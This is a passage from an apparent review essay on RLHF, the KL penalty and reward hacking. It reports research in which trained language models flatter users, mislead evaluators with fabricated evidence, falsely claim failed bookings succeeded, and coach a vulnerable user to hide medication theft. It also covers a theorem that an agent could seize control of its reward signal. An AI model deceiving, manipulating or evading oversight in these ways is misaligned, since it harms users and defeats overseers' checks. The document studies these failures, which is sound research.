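Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy. But employees quoted in Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* recall that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. The version had won its live comparison partly because people came back to it more often. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more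 agreeable left it validating user delusions*, management approved the release to prioritize such engagement metrics, and the version OpenAI restored also had problems with sycophancy.

OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's personality or behavior, even when metrics look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests, give hands-on testing more weight, let volunteers try some models early and base more of its feedback on long-term satisfaction.

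### Evidence from before the incident

Earlier research had already documented most of the mechanism. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined 15,000 pairs of responses from the human comparisons used to train Bai and colleagues' assistant. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted people's choices 71.3% of the time, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Any single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by at most about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, though not always the strongest. Truthfulness also made people more likely to prefer a response.

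The team then tested the reward model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a reply that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that also explained the error usually scored higher than the false reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the false reply still scored higher 45% of the time. This was a severe test, since each false reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 samples under a related reward model. Crowdworkers, who could not look up the facts, also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

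Best-of-n selection gave mixed results. Using Claude 2's reward model to choose among up to 32 samples made the answers less likely to adopt a user's wrong suggestion or repeat a user's mistake. But the same reward model selected less sycophantic answers when the conversation it scored opened with a request for the truth. In a harder test, the team drew 4,096 samples from a model instructed to be sycophantic. On the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the selected replies were still sycophantic, compared with 25% for a selector that always prefers a truthful reply. So for about half of these misconceptions, the reward model selected a sycophantic reply when a truthful one was available.

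During reinforcement learning, Claude 2 became more likely to give biased feedback on users' work and to repeat their mistakes. But it was already somewhat sycophantic before this stage, and Sharma and colleagues infer that pretraining and supervised fine-tuning probably contributed. A policy that a KL penalty keeps close to such a model needs to change only a little to become more sycophantic.

### The size of the preference for agreement

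Agreeing with the user is often correct, so a preference for agreement is not necessarily a bias. To separate warranted from unwarranted agreement, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to judge how far each response in three sets of human comparisons agreed with the user, and whether the user's claim deserved agreement.

| Dataset | Preferred response agreed more | Equally | Less |
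|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% |

Excluding ties, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52.5% in the third, which sampled annotators from five countries to study diverse values. Much of the preference was for agreeing with valid claims. On invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the more agreeable response won more often than it lost by 23.4 percentage points in Chatbot Arena, but lost slightly more often than it won in Community Alignment.

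These results weaken the simple explanation that raters like to see users flattered. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest instead that a reward model trained mostly on valid claims learns to reward agreement in general, including agreement with false ones.

### How training amplifies it

A modest preference can still produce a strong habit. Suppose that agreeing replies score δ points higher than correcting ones and are otherwise alike. Under the formula for the optimal penalized policy, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(δ/β). A 59% chance of winning corresponds to a δ of 0.36 points under the Bradley–Terry model, and a 52.5% chance to 0.10. If the reference policy agrees in 20% of its replies, the trained policy agrees this often:

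| Chance that the agreeing reply wins | β = 1 | β = 0.2 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.5% | 22% | 29% | 40% |
| 59% | 26% | 61% | 90% |

Reaching the 90% in the last column requires a KL divergence of only 1.2 nats. Real reward model scores also depend on accuracy, tone and many other qualities, so the table shows the scale of the effect and is not a forecast.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive the general rule. Let p be the reference policy's probability of agreeing with a false claim, and let m₁ and m₀ be the averages of exp(r/β) over its agreeing and correcting replies. With β again as the penalty coefficient, training changes the probability of agreement by

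p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z.

The change is positive when m₁ exceeds m₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the reference policy almost always corrects the claim, so firm knowledge protects against sycophancy unless the reward gap is large. When β is small, a few agreeing replies with extreme scores can dominate m₁ and make the change positive, even if correcting replies score higher on average.

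OpenAI's new thumbs signal could have reversed the direction of training if it had enough weight in the total reward. In an invented example, the primary reward scores needless agreement 0.2 points below an honest reply, while the thumbs signal scores it 0.5 points above. If the thumbs signal makes up 20% of the total, agreement loses 0.06 points, and at β = 0.1 its share of replies falls from 20% to 12%. If the signal makes up 40%, agreement gains 0.08 points and its share rises to 36%. Doubling β would limit the increase to 27%, but no value of β would bring the share below 20% in this example.

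Shapira and colleagues also measured how often public reward models favor agreement. They took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges a right one, and sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Best-of-n selection made a model more sycophantic on those prompts and less so on the others, as the theory predicts. Across all the prompts, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than its supervised starting point.

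Their remedy changes the reward but not the KL penalty. They subtract β log(m₁/m₀) from the reward for replies that agree with a false claim, whenever that quantity is positive. This yields the policy closest to the ordinary RLHF solution among those that agree with the claim no more often than the reference policy does. They have not trained a model this way. Doing so would require a reliable detector of unwarranted agreement, and the policy might learn to exploit the detector.

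### A similar reward at Meta

The closest published parallel to OpenAI's thumbs signal comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji from users, which happened to about one in a thousand. They combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, and applied a KL penalty throughout. Each version of the model then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

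| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | | | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The replies became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they did not get longer. Reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the model also learned to end conversations. At the highest weight, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to a user who was typing nonsense.

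Han and colleagues did not vary the KL penalty, so their experiment can't show how much it restrained the model. It does show that this kind of drift can occur even with a penalty. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a KL divergence of less than 0.02 nats. The reward model was also poor at telling true answers from false ones, so accuracy depended on the other rewards.

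### Effects on users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found sycophancy in many models besides GPT-4o. They gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were at fault in a dispute. Readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

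In a follow-up experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either affirmed them or didn't. Those with the affirming chatbot rated themselves about 1 point more in the right on a seven-point scale and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality and trusted it more. An experiment in which 804 people read about an invented dispute gave larger effects in the same directions.

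People can recognize flattery and do not always want more of it. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), participants rated highly sycophantic chatbots as more sycophantic than restrained ones by 2.3 standard deviations. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions, from strict objectivity to outright flattery. When a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong answer, the objective version ended up correct 81.9% of the time, the ordinary version 59.6% and the most flattering one 8.7%. Yet when 200 people each discussed policy questions with one of the four versions, the objective version scored lower than the ordinary one, by 0.78 points out of five for respect and 0.52 for trust. The flattering versions scored no higher than the ordinary one. The instructions also changed the model's tone, so people may have disliked bluntness more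 than disagreement. In a separate test with 198 people, the quality of emails written with the model's help did not detectably differ among the four versions.

The best evidence against alarm comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). In the study, 1,500 participants said which way they were leaning on tasks such as investing or sharing money, then made their decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the participant's leaning. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together, apparently because it also gave them useful information. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% expected the opposite. A more sycophantic version weakened the effect but still didn't drive people further apart than having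 no chatbot. Participants found that version less useful and less enjoyable.

The harm thus seems to depend on the setting, and is clearest in personal disputes, where the user supplies most of the facts. Approval may rise as a blunt assistant becomes agreeable, then level off or fall as it becomes more so. A reward model that has learned only the rising part would keep rewarding agreeableness past that point, much as the proxy in Gao and colleagues' example rewards length after it has stopped helping.

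### Reward, release or optimization

OpenAI did not mention a KL penalty in either of its posts and did not publish a coefficient, so outsiders cannot tell whether a stronger penalty would have prevented the change. The reference policy may itself have been flattering, since OpenAI fine-tunes its models on responses written by people or by existing models.

It is also unclear how much the thumbs signal contributed to the flattery, since OpenAI published no separate results for each change. Memory may also have contributed. Across 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a matching profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points, with no further training. OpenAI has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence that it does so broadly.

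A competing explanation is that the optimization worked as intended and the faults lay in the feedback signal and the decision to release. OpenAI's account largely supports this, especially the live comparison, in which real users liked the new model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the proxy score rose while the gold score fell. At OpenAI, the reward and users' immediate approval apparently rose together. Both were poor guides to what was good for users, so neither a better optimizer nor a reward model that perfectly predicted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would have fixed the problem.

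But the strength of optimization still matters when the signal is flawed. Han and colleagues saw repeated goodbyes when heart reactions had a weight of 0.3, but none at 0.1. Both runs used the same signal and a KL penalty. OpenAI likewise describes a useful signal that, combined with other changes, came to have too much influence.

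## Manipulation and deception already present in human text

Besides flattery, the text that language models train on contains sales pitches, propaganda, excuses and lies, and a policy can use any of them to win approval it hasn't earned while staying close to human writing. Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) point out in *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that language models can imitate people's persuasive and manipulative tactics. They class this problem among those that no improved version of RLHF can fully solve, because RLHF rewards what people approve of, which can differ from what is good.

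The KL penalty does little to discourage manipulative or deceptive tactics that already appear in human text. If the reference policy uses a tactic in one response out of a thousand, then by the log(1/p) rule, using it in every response adds at most 6.9 nats of KL divergence. At β = 0.1, the penalty is at most 0.69 points of reward.

The penalty can work against honesty, because it measures distance from what the reference policy usually writes. Suppose that, when a customer complains, the reference policy admits fault in one reply out of a hundred and makes an excuse in the others. A policy that always admits fault then has a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from the reference, compared with only 0.01 for one that always makes an excuse.

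### Wrong answers that evaluators accept

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder to catch. In their reading task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on examples and then trained it with PPO against one of two reward models. The first was trained on people's judgments of arguments in this task, and the second on general Chatbot Arena votes.

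In their programming task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote solutions to problems that came with 34 tests on average. In a pilot study, evaluators usually wrote two or three simple tests of their own. To imitate the evaluators, the team rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests.

The team then hired 35 experienced readers to judge answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students who knew Python to judge programs, with ten minutes for each and the ability to run them. Neither group knew whether an output came from before or after RLHF, and both earned more for correct judgments.

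| | Reading, task reward | Reading, Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
| Judgments that were wrong, before RLHF | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
| Judgments that were wrong, after RLHF | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, before RLHF | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong outputs accepted, after RLHF | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

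After RLHF, evaluators approved of more of the model's answers, though the answers were hardly more correct. Before RLHF, the model often undermined its wrong answers by defending first one choice and then the other. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more convincing. One evaluator agreed with a wrong answer about academic publishing, citing its fabricated statistics as the reason. The programs the model wrote after RLHF were also harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

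These changes could have taken very little KL divergence. Suppose evaluators accept a fraction p of the original model's wrong arguments, and training only changes the mix of arguments so that they accept a fraction q. If all questions are alike, the smallest divergence that does this is

q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This comes to 0.12, 0.11 and 0.07 nats for the three columns of the table. The trained policies surely moved further than that, but a limit tight enough to rule out the change would also rule out almost any improvement. Wen and colleagues say they followed common PPO practice, using the trlx library, but don't state a KL coefficient.

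Training policies directly on correctness improved accuracy, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less, so the misleading arguments came largely from errors in the reward.

### A dispute over the reading task

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll question this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that neither reward model received the passage during PPO, so neither could check an answer against it. The policy received only the opening of each passage. In 86% to 88% of cases, GPT-4o judged that this opening contained too little information to determine the answer. When they reran the training with the Arena reward model, the policies learned to pick the same letter about 98% of the time.

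They then gave the full passage to both models, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, the policy did little better than chance, although its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming task, they found that the code had cut off about a third of the prompts. It also limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Wen and colleagues told them that the missing information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either. But the paper doesn't mention the cuts, and a developer would normally give a model the passage it has to answer questions about.

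The human judgments remain good evidence that these particular policies misled people, but weak evidence that ordinary RLHF would produce such policies. Chandna and colleagues mention having to retune the KL penalty for the new model, so the original training probably used one too. If it did, then under a penalty the policy became more persuasive when the reward could not measure accuracy and more accurate when it could. In that case, the penalty did not determine the direction of training, just as it did not in the GPT-2 run with the reversed reward.

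### Targeting users who are easily swayed

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on ratings from simulated users. Another language model played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The conversations involved harmful habits, failed bookings, risky decisions and politics.

In each round, the team treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. It then trained the policy with Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), a method related to DPO that uses individual good and bad examples instead of pairs.

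The starting model had safety training and behaved well in almost all of these conversations, but harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds. One simulated user, a pharmacist with a gambling habit, was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained policy called her plan clever and told her how to keep the theft from showing up in the inventory. The policy also learned to respond to failed bookings by claiming they had succeeded or by talking the user out of the trip.

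At first, every simulated user rewarded such replies. The team then repeated the conversations about harmful habits, but this time only 2% of users rewarded encouragement. Their profiles described them as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to encourage these users' habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The policy learned the harmful behavior faster when a favorite color replaced gullibility as the trait that distinguished users, with red for those who could be swayed and blue for the rest. In another version, the opening messages didn't indicate which users could be swayed, so the policy had to work this out during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with users who could be swayed and 20% of conversations with other users.

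Targeting also keeps the average KL divergence low. If the reference policy encourages a harmful habit in one reply out of a thousand, a policy that always encourages it diverges by 6.9 nats for each affected user. If only 2% of users are affected, the average across all users is 0.14 nats, so a developer monitoring the average would see almost no change. Standard tests could also miss the behavior. With 2% of users open to influence, the trained policy scored about the same as the starting model on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks.

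Williams and colleagues set KTO's β to 0.1. As in DPO, this coefficient controls how strongly the loss ties the policy to a reference policy. They list no separate KL penalty, and their description of the algorithm doesn't specify whether the reference stayed fixed or was updated to the latest policy after each round. If it was updated, it would provide little protection. For example, a behavior that starts in one reply in a thousand would appear in 95% of replies after nine rounds if its odds tripled each round. The KL divergence in each round would be at most 0.15 nats, but the final policy would be 6.4 nats from the original.

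### Safeguards that made manipulation subtler

Williams and colleagues tried mixing ordinary safety data into the training. Even when it made up 75% of the data, harmful behavior fell only slightly, while scores on the safety benchmarks improved. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each training round, which helped in some settings, but not reliably. In the booking conversations, the filter stopped the policy from claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the policy steered users away from booking instead.

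The simulation exaggerates some of the pressures on a deployed chatbot. Every booking failed, and users who took a harmful risk always had a good experience afterwards. Williams and colleagues present the results as evidence that such behavior can emerge, not as an estimate of how common it is. Carroll worked on both this study and the critique of Wen and colleagues' paper. In the critique, Carroll and coauthors accept that optimizing for user feedback has made deployed systems mislead people, but they regard feedback from paid annotators as importantly different. One difference, which Williams and colleagues point out, is that a policy usually has no information about the annotator who will rate it, so it can't tailor its tactics to that person.

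### Fluency and honesty

The KL penalty depends on the probability of a string of words, and gibberish is improbable in almost any context. The highest-reward text that Kwa and colleagues found in their search had a log-probability of about −1,340 under Llama, so a policy that always produced it would have a KL divergence of about 1,340 nats from Llama.

Honesty depends on how the words relate to the facts and to what the speaker knows. "Your tickets are booked" is equally fluent whether or not the booking went through. If the reference policy wrote this after 2% of failed bookings, a policy that wrote it after every failed booking would have a KL divergence of 3.9 nats from the reference in those cases.

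The anchor contains some information about truth. Much of the text behind it comes from sincere, informed writers, so a pretrained model usually gives low probability to well-known falsehoods. This information is less useful when the text alone doesn't show whether a claim is true, as when a policy reports on an action the user can't see or gives advice whose bad results appear only later. Liars also imitate honest people, so a convincing lie scores much like the truth on any measure based on wording.

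Wen and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier applied to a model's internal activations, to detect incorrect programs. It worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but hardly better than chance on a policy trained with ordinary RLHF.

### Changing the pretraining data

If the anchor contains manipulation because human text does, developers could change what the model learns during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) compared five pretraining objectives on three tasks. The best was conditional training, in which a reward model scores the pretraining text and the language model learns to predict text given its score. Developers can then condition on a high score when using the model. Conditional training satisfied human preferences much better than ordinary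 pretraining followed by fine-tuning with feedback, and it preserved performance on other tasks.

Conditioning on a high score multiplies each text's original probability by its chance of scoring high, then rescales the results to sum to one. The optimal KL-penalized policy has the same form, so conditional training also depends on the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to confident lies, those lies become more common in the anchor itself.

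Another approach changes the training data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. They removed most of this text from one model's data. For two others, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, describing AI systems that behaved badly or well. The models then chose between an acceptable and a harmful action in 4,174 scenarios involving deception, power-seeking and similar risks. The synthetic documents covered only some of these scenarios.

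| Pretraining data | Harmful choices, covered scenarios | Harmful choices, other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. The difference persisted after supervised fine-tuning on 2.15 million conversations and DPO on 270,000 pairs of responses. On the covered scenarios, with a system prompt calling for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with unchanged data chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. Surprisingly, the model with bad examples was also less harmful than the one with unchanged data. Tice and colleagues suggest that seeing more bad behavior early on may make that behavior easier for later training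 to target.

The study did not include reinforcement learning against a reward model, but the formula for the optimal penalized policy can be used to estimate its effect. If the reward favors the harmful choice by 0.1 points at β = 0.1, training would raise that choice's share from 34% to 58% in one model and from 9% to 21% in the other. If the reward favors it by 0.5 points, the shares would become 99% and 94%. Better pretraining data therefore helps against small reward errors but makes little difference against large, persistent ones.

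The experiment also tests a narrower change than removing manipulation from human text, because the added documents describe AI systems. The models only chose between two written options, so it is unclear how far the results apply to a policy that writes freely and is rewarded for persuading people.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) provides evidence that the effects of changing pretraining data can last. Models pretrained without certain hazardous material resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning designed to undo the safeguard. This was more than ten times the resistance of the best methods applied after pretraining. But manipulation is harder to filter out than specialized knowledge, because persuasion and lying appear throughout novels, news reports and ordinary conversation. A model without any grasp of them would misunderstand much of what people write.

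### The case for a human anchor

Human text also contains norms of honesty and cooperation, and Williams and colleagues saw traces of these norms even in harmful policies. When they had a trained policy write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. They call this motivated reasoning because the policy gave this justification whether or not it fitted the facts.

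Supervised fine-tuning can strengthen these norms before reward training begins. If it makes a deceptive manner a hundred times rarer in the reference policy, a policy that always adopts that manner requires 4.6 more nats of KL divergence. This helps, but Llama 3's safety training did not prevent harmful behavior from emerging in a few rounds.

Deception doesn't require a prior trained on human text, either. Casper and colleagues describe a robotic hand trained to grasp an object using feedback from people who saw only flat images. The hand learned to move between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. It had no language model to imitate, and the deception arose because the reward depended on what people could see.

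Removing the anchor would therefore leave the incentive to mislead in place and give the policy more ways to act on it. Neither Wen and colleagues nor Williams and colleagues compared penalty strengths, so the size of this effect is unknown. But people have long experience with human forms of manipulation, and language models can detect some of them. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, the filter usually caught open encouragement of harmful habits and extreme political agreement, but often missed subtler attempts to steer users.

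## Anchoring to a model that imitates people

Manipulation and lies are common in human text, so an anchor trained on that text can't be expected to exclude them. But a policy can also stay close to its anchor while doing things people would never do. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) traces this problem to the reference policy, which is only a model trained to predict what people do. In unfamiliar situations, its predictions are uncertain, so it assigns some probability to actions people would never take. Reinforcement learning can then make those actions more likely.

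### Close to the imitator but far from the people

Let τ be the trusted policy, which is how the people being imitated behave. Let ρ be the reference policy, a model that imitates them by predicting their behavior, and let π be the policy trained with RLHF. Developers want π to stay close to τ, but they can only measure its distance from ρ.

Cohen and colleagues show with a two-outcome example how different these distances can be. Suppose every action is either good or bad, and the trusted policy never takes the bad one. The imitator takes it 1% of the time, and the trained policy matches the imitator exactly. Then

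- KL(τ‖ρ) = log(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats
- KL(π‖ρ) = 0
- KL(π‖τ) = ∞.

The last value is infinite because the trained policy sometimes takes an action that has zero probability under the trusted policy. This happens even though the imitator predicts people well and the trained policy is identical to it.

The imitator's training minimizes KL(τ‖ρ), which averages over what people do. An act that people never commit doesn't appear in that average, so giving it probability raises the training loss only by taking probability away from real behavior, here by 0.01 nats per decision.

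Making the bad act certain requires a KL divergence of 4.6 nats from this imitator. More observations of the same situation would raise that figure slowly. If an imitator starts with one imaginary observation of each outcome and is then trained on 1,000 observations of people acting well, it gives the bad act a probability of 1 in 1,002, and making the act certain takes 6.9 nats. After a million observations, it takes 13.8 nats. In a new situation, the imitator has no observations to learn from. Quantilization has the same weakness because it limits how many times more likely an act can be under the policy than under the imitator, rather than how many times more likely it can be than among people.

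### A theorem about new situations

The main theorem concerns an idealized imitator that faces a single, lifelong sequence of actions and observations. Trusted people choose the first k actions, and the imitator predicts how they would continue. It considers every computer program that could make such predictions and gives each a starting weight of 2^(−n), where n is the program's length in bits. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as data arrives. This scheme, called Solomonoff induction, favors simple explanations but doesn't rule out complicated ones.

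The description length of an object, written K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. A string of a million zeros has a small K because a short loop can print it. A record of a million coin flips usually has a K of about a million.

The theorem states that when a simple event happens for the first time, some policy can earn almost the maximum reward from then on while staying close to the imitator. Let E be the event, h the history so far, and U a reward between 0 and 1 for the agent's whole history. Let V* be the highest average reward that any policy could achieve, as the Bayesian model predicts it. For any target v below V*, there is a policy π that earns more than v and satisfies

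KL(π‖ρ) ≤ Δ log 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v ρ(h)) + d.

The product v ρ(h) is the target multiplied by the probability that the Bayesian model assigns to the history. The target v can be chosen to make this product easier to describe, perhaps with some loss of reward. The constant d covers the code for a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. The printed theorem divides Δ by log 2 instead of multiplying by it, which gives a looser limit than the proof supports.

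The proof pairs each program in the imitator's collection with a twin that makes the same predictions until E happens, then predicts that people will pursue U. The twin needs at most Δ extra bits, so its starting weight is at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's. Data from before E cannot change that ratio because both programs predict it identically, so when E happens, the twins together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.

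The imitator therefore gives any sequence of actions, however long, at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy gives it, so the log-ratio never exceeds Δ log 2. In effect, the policy's KL divergence from the imitator rises sharply once, when the policy switches to seeking reward, and barely rises afterwards. Before the switch, the policy can copy the imitator exactly and use none of its KL allowance.

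Cohen and colleagues call d small but give no figure. If Δ were 1,000 bits, the limit would be 693 nats, far more than the 10 nats Ziegler and colleagues allowed for a short text. But that limit would cover everything the agent did for the rest of its life. A policy that averaged 0.1 nats per token would reach it after about 7,000 tokens.

Cohen and colleagues assume rather than prove that earning nearly the maximum reward is harmful, at least for a capable agent with an imperfect reward. In their example, the agent could secure maximum reward permanently only by taking control of the reward signal and stopping people from interfering. The theorem implies that a KL limit above Δ log 2 wouldn't rule this out, even if the people in the training data would never do it.

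### Why more training data hardly helps

The limit does not depend directly on k, the number of human actions the imitator has learned from. More data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred, so the next unprecedented event takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in an adult's past month with the simplest one in a baby's second month. The adult's is more complex, but the difference is small considering how much more the adult has seen.

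To prove that this growth is extremely slow, they treat the arrival of a particular time step as an event. Most numbers near 2¹⁰⁰ take about 100 bits to describe, but 2¹⁰⁰ itself takes far fewer. However long the training data runs, some later step has a short description. The description length of the simplest event still to come increases more slowly than any computable function that grows without bound. Even the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data eventually overtakes it. The largest KL limit that would still prevent near-maximal reward can therefore rise only very slowly.

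This result gives no upper limit on when the event occurs, and no real system will run for 2¹⁰⁰ steps. In practice, the argument depends on how often simple surprises occur. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### A teacher who stops talking

To test whether a real language model behaves similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, a pretrained model without further tuning. They trained a policy to write a teacher's lines in a conversation, while Mixtral wrote the student's replies. A sentiment classifier scored each reply from 0 to 1, and the policy's reward was the sum of these scores over a 256-token conversation. Mixtral also served as the reference policy.

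They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token but couldn't find a workable coefficient. Once the policy found a rewarding strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and any penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning at all. They therefore built a network that enforced a fixed KL budget of either 10 or 20 nats for the whole conversation. Even the larger budget averages only 0.08 nats per token, about a fifth of what Ziegler and colleagues allowed in their sentiment runs.

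The policy, playing the teacher, learned to say nothing. When the teacher was silent, the student tended to be silent too, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Because empty lines use few tokens, the policy could earn this score many times in one conversation. With a KL budget of 20 nats, it also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that switch, and the policy was only moderately successful at keeping the student silent.

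Most of the KL divergence came in the first few replies, because Mixtral readily continued the pattern of silence once it began. Gwern's looping tunes had the same property. When the team doubled the conversation's length without changing the budget, silence became more frequent at 20 nats and stayed about as frequent at 10, although the divergence per token had halved. Cohen and colleagues advise developers to monitor the total KL divergence, because an average per token can hide such a switch.

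When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it preferred the untrained model's over the 10-nat policy's 85% of the time and over the 20-nat policy's 89% of the time. It also usually judged the untrained model's transcripts to be more complex and less predictable.

The log(1/p) rule equates 10 nats with one conversation in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 teachers in the training data repeatedly answered remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. They infer that the policy moved further from the people behind the data than from Mixtral. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how often such silence occurs, and web text may contain damaged or unfinished transcripts in which speakers' names appear without any words. The 10-nat policy also wasn't completely silent, so the one-in-22,000 figure doesn't apply to it exactly.

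Cohen and colleagues say the experiment supports most of their argument. Mixtral gave some probability to behavior that people would hardly ever show, especially simple behavior, and reinforcement learning amplified it. But the experiment doesn't support the claim that policies earning nearly the maximum reward are simple because they maximize reward. Silence happened to be both simple and rewarding in this task. They also say both Mixtral and their reinforcement learning were too weak to test the theorem directly. The peer-reviewed version, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), still describes current systems as too weak to show the predicted failure precisely.

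### Real networks and real penalties

The two-outcome example applies to any model trained to predict people, since it depends only on how the loss treats acts that people never commit. The theorem assumes Solomonoff induction, which can't be computed exactly and keeps a weighted list of every program. A neural network keeps no such list. Cohen and colleagues cite Ilya Sutskever's argument that networks generalize well because they approximate a preference for short programs. They also argue that a failure of ideal reasoning should worry anyone building systems that reason more and more carefully. Neither argument shows that a trained network's probabilities come close to the theorem's bound.

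The biggest gap in the Mixtral experiment is that it involves repeating a pattern rather than carrying out a plan. Silence is easy to predict after a few silent turns, so continuing it adds little KL divergence. A plan to seize control of a reward signal would involve many different actions, and a network might predict each of them poorly. If the divergence averaged 1 nat per token, a 1,000-token plan would add up to 1,000 nats. The ideal imitator avoids this accumulation because some of its programs can already work out the plan. To avoid it too, a network would need to predict a capable reward seeker after seeing a few of its actions, and the experiment doesn't test whether it can.

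The theorem also assumes a lifelong sequence, whereas an episode in ordinary RLHF is usually one prompt and one reply, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes. With only one reply, the policy can't spread the penalty for switching over later replies, and it gains nothing by waiting for an unprecedented event.

Longer episodes give a policy more rewards to offset the KL penalty. At β = 0.1, a divergence of 693 nats has a penalty of about 69 points. A policy that gained half a point from each reward would offset this after 139 rewards in one episode, but could not do so in an episode with only one reward. The theorem is therefore more relevant to agents that work on long tasks than to chatbots trained on separate replies. Penalizing each reply separately also doesn't limit the total divergence over a chatbot's lifetime,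 since 1,000 replies at 10 nats each add up to 10,000 nats.

### Objections to imitation as a safeguard

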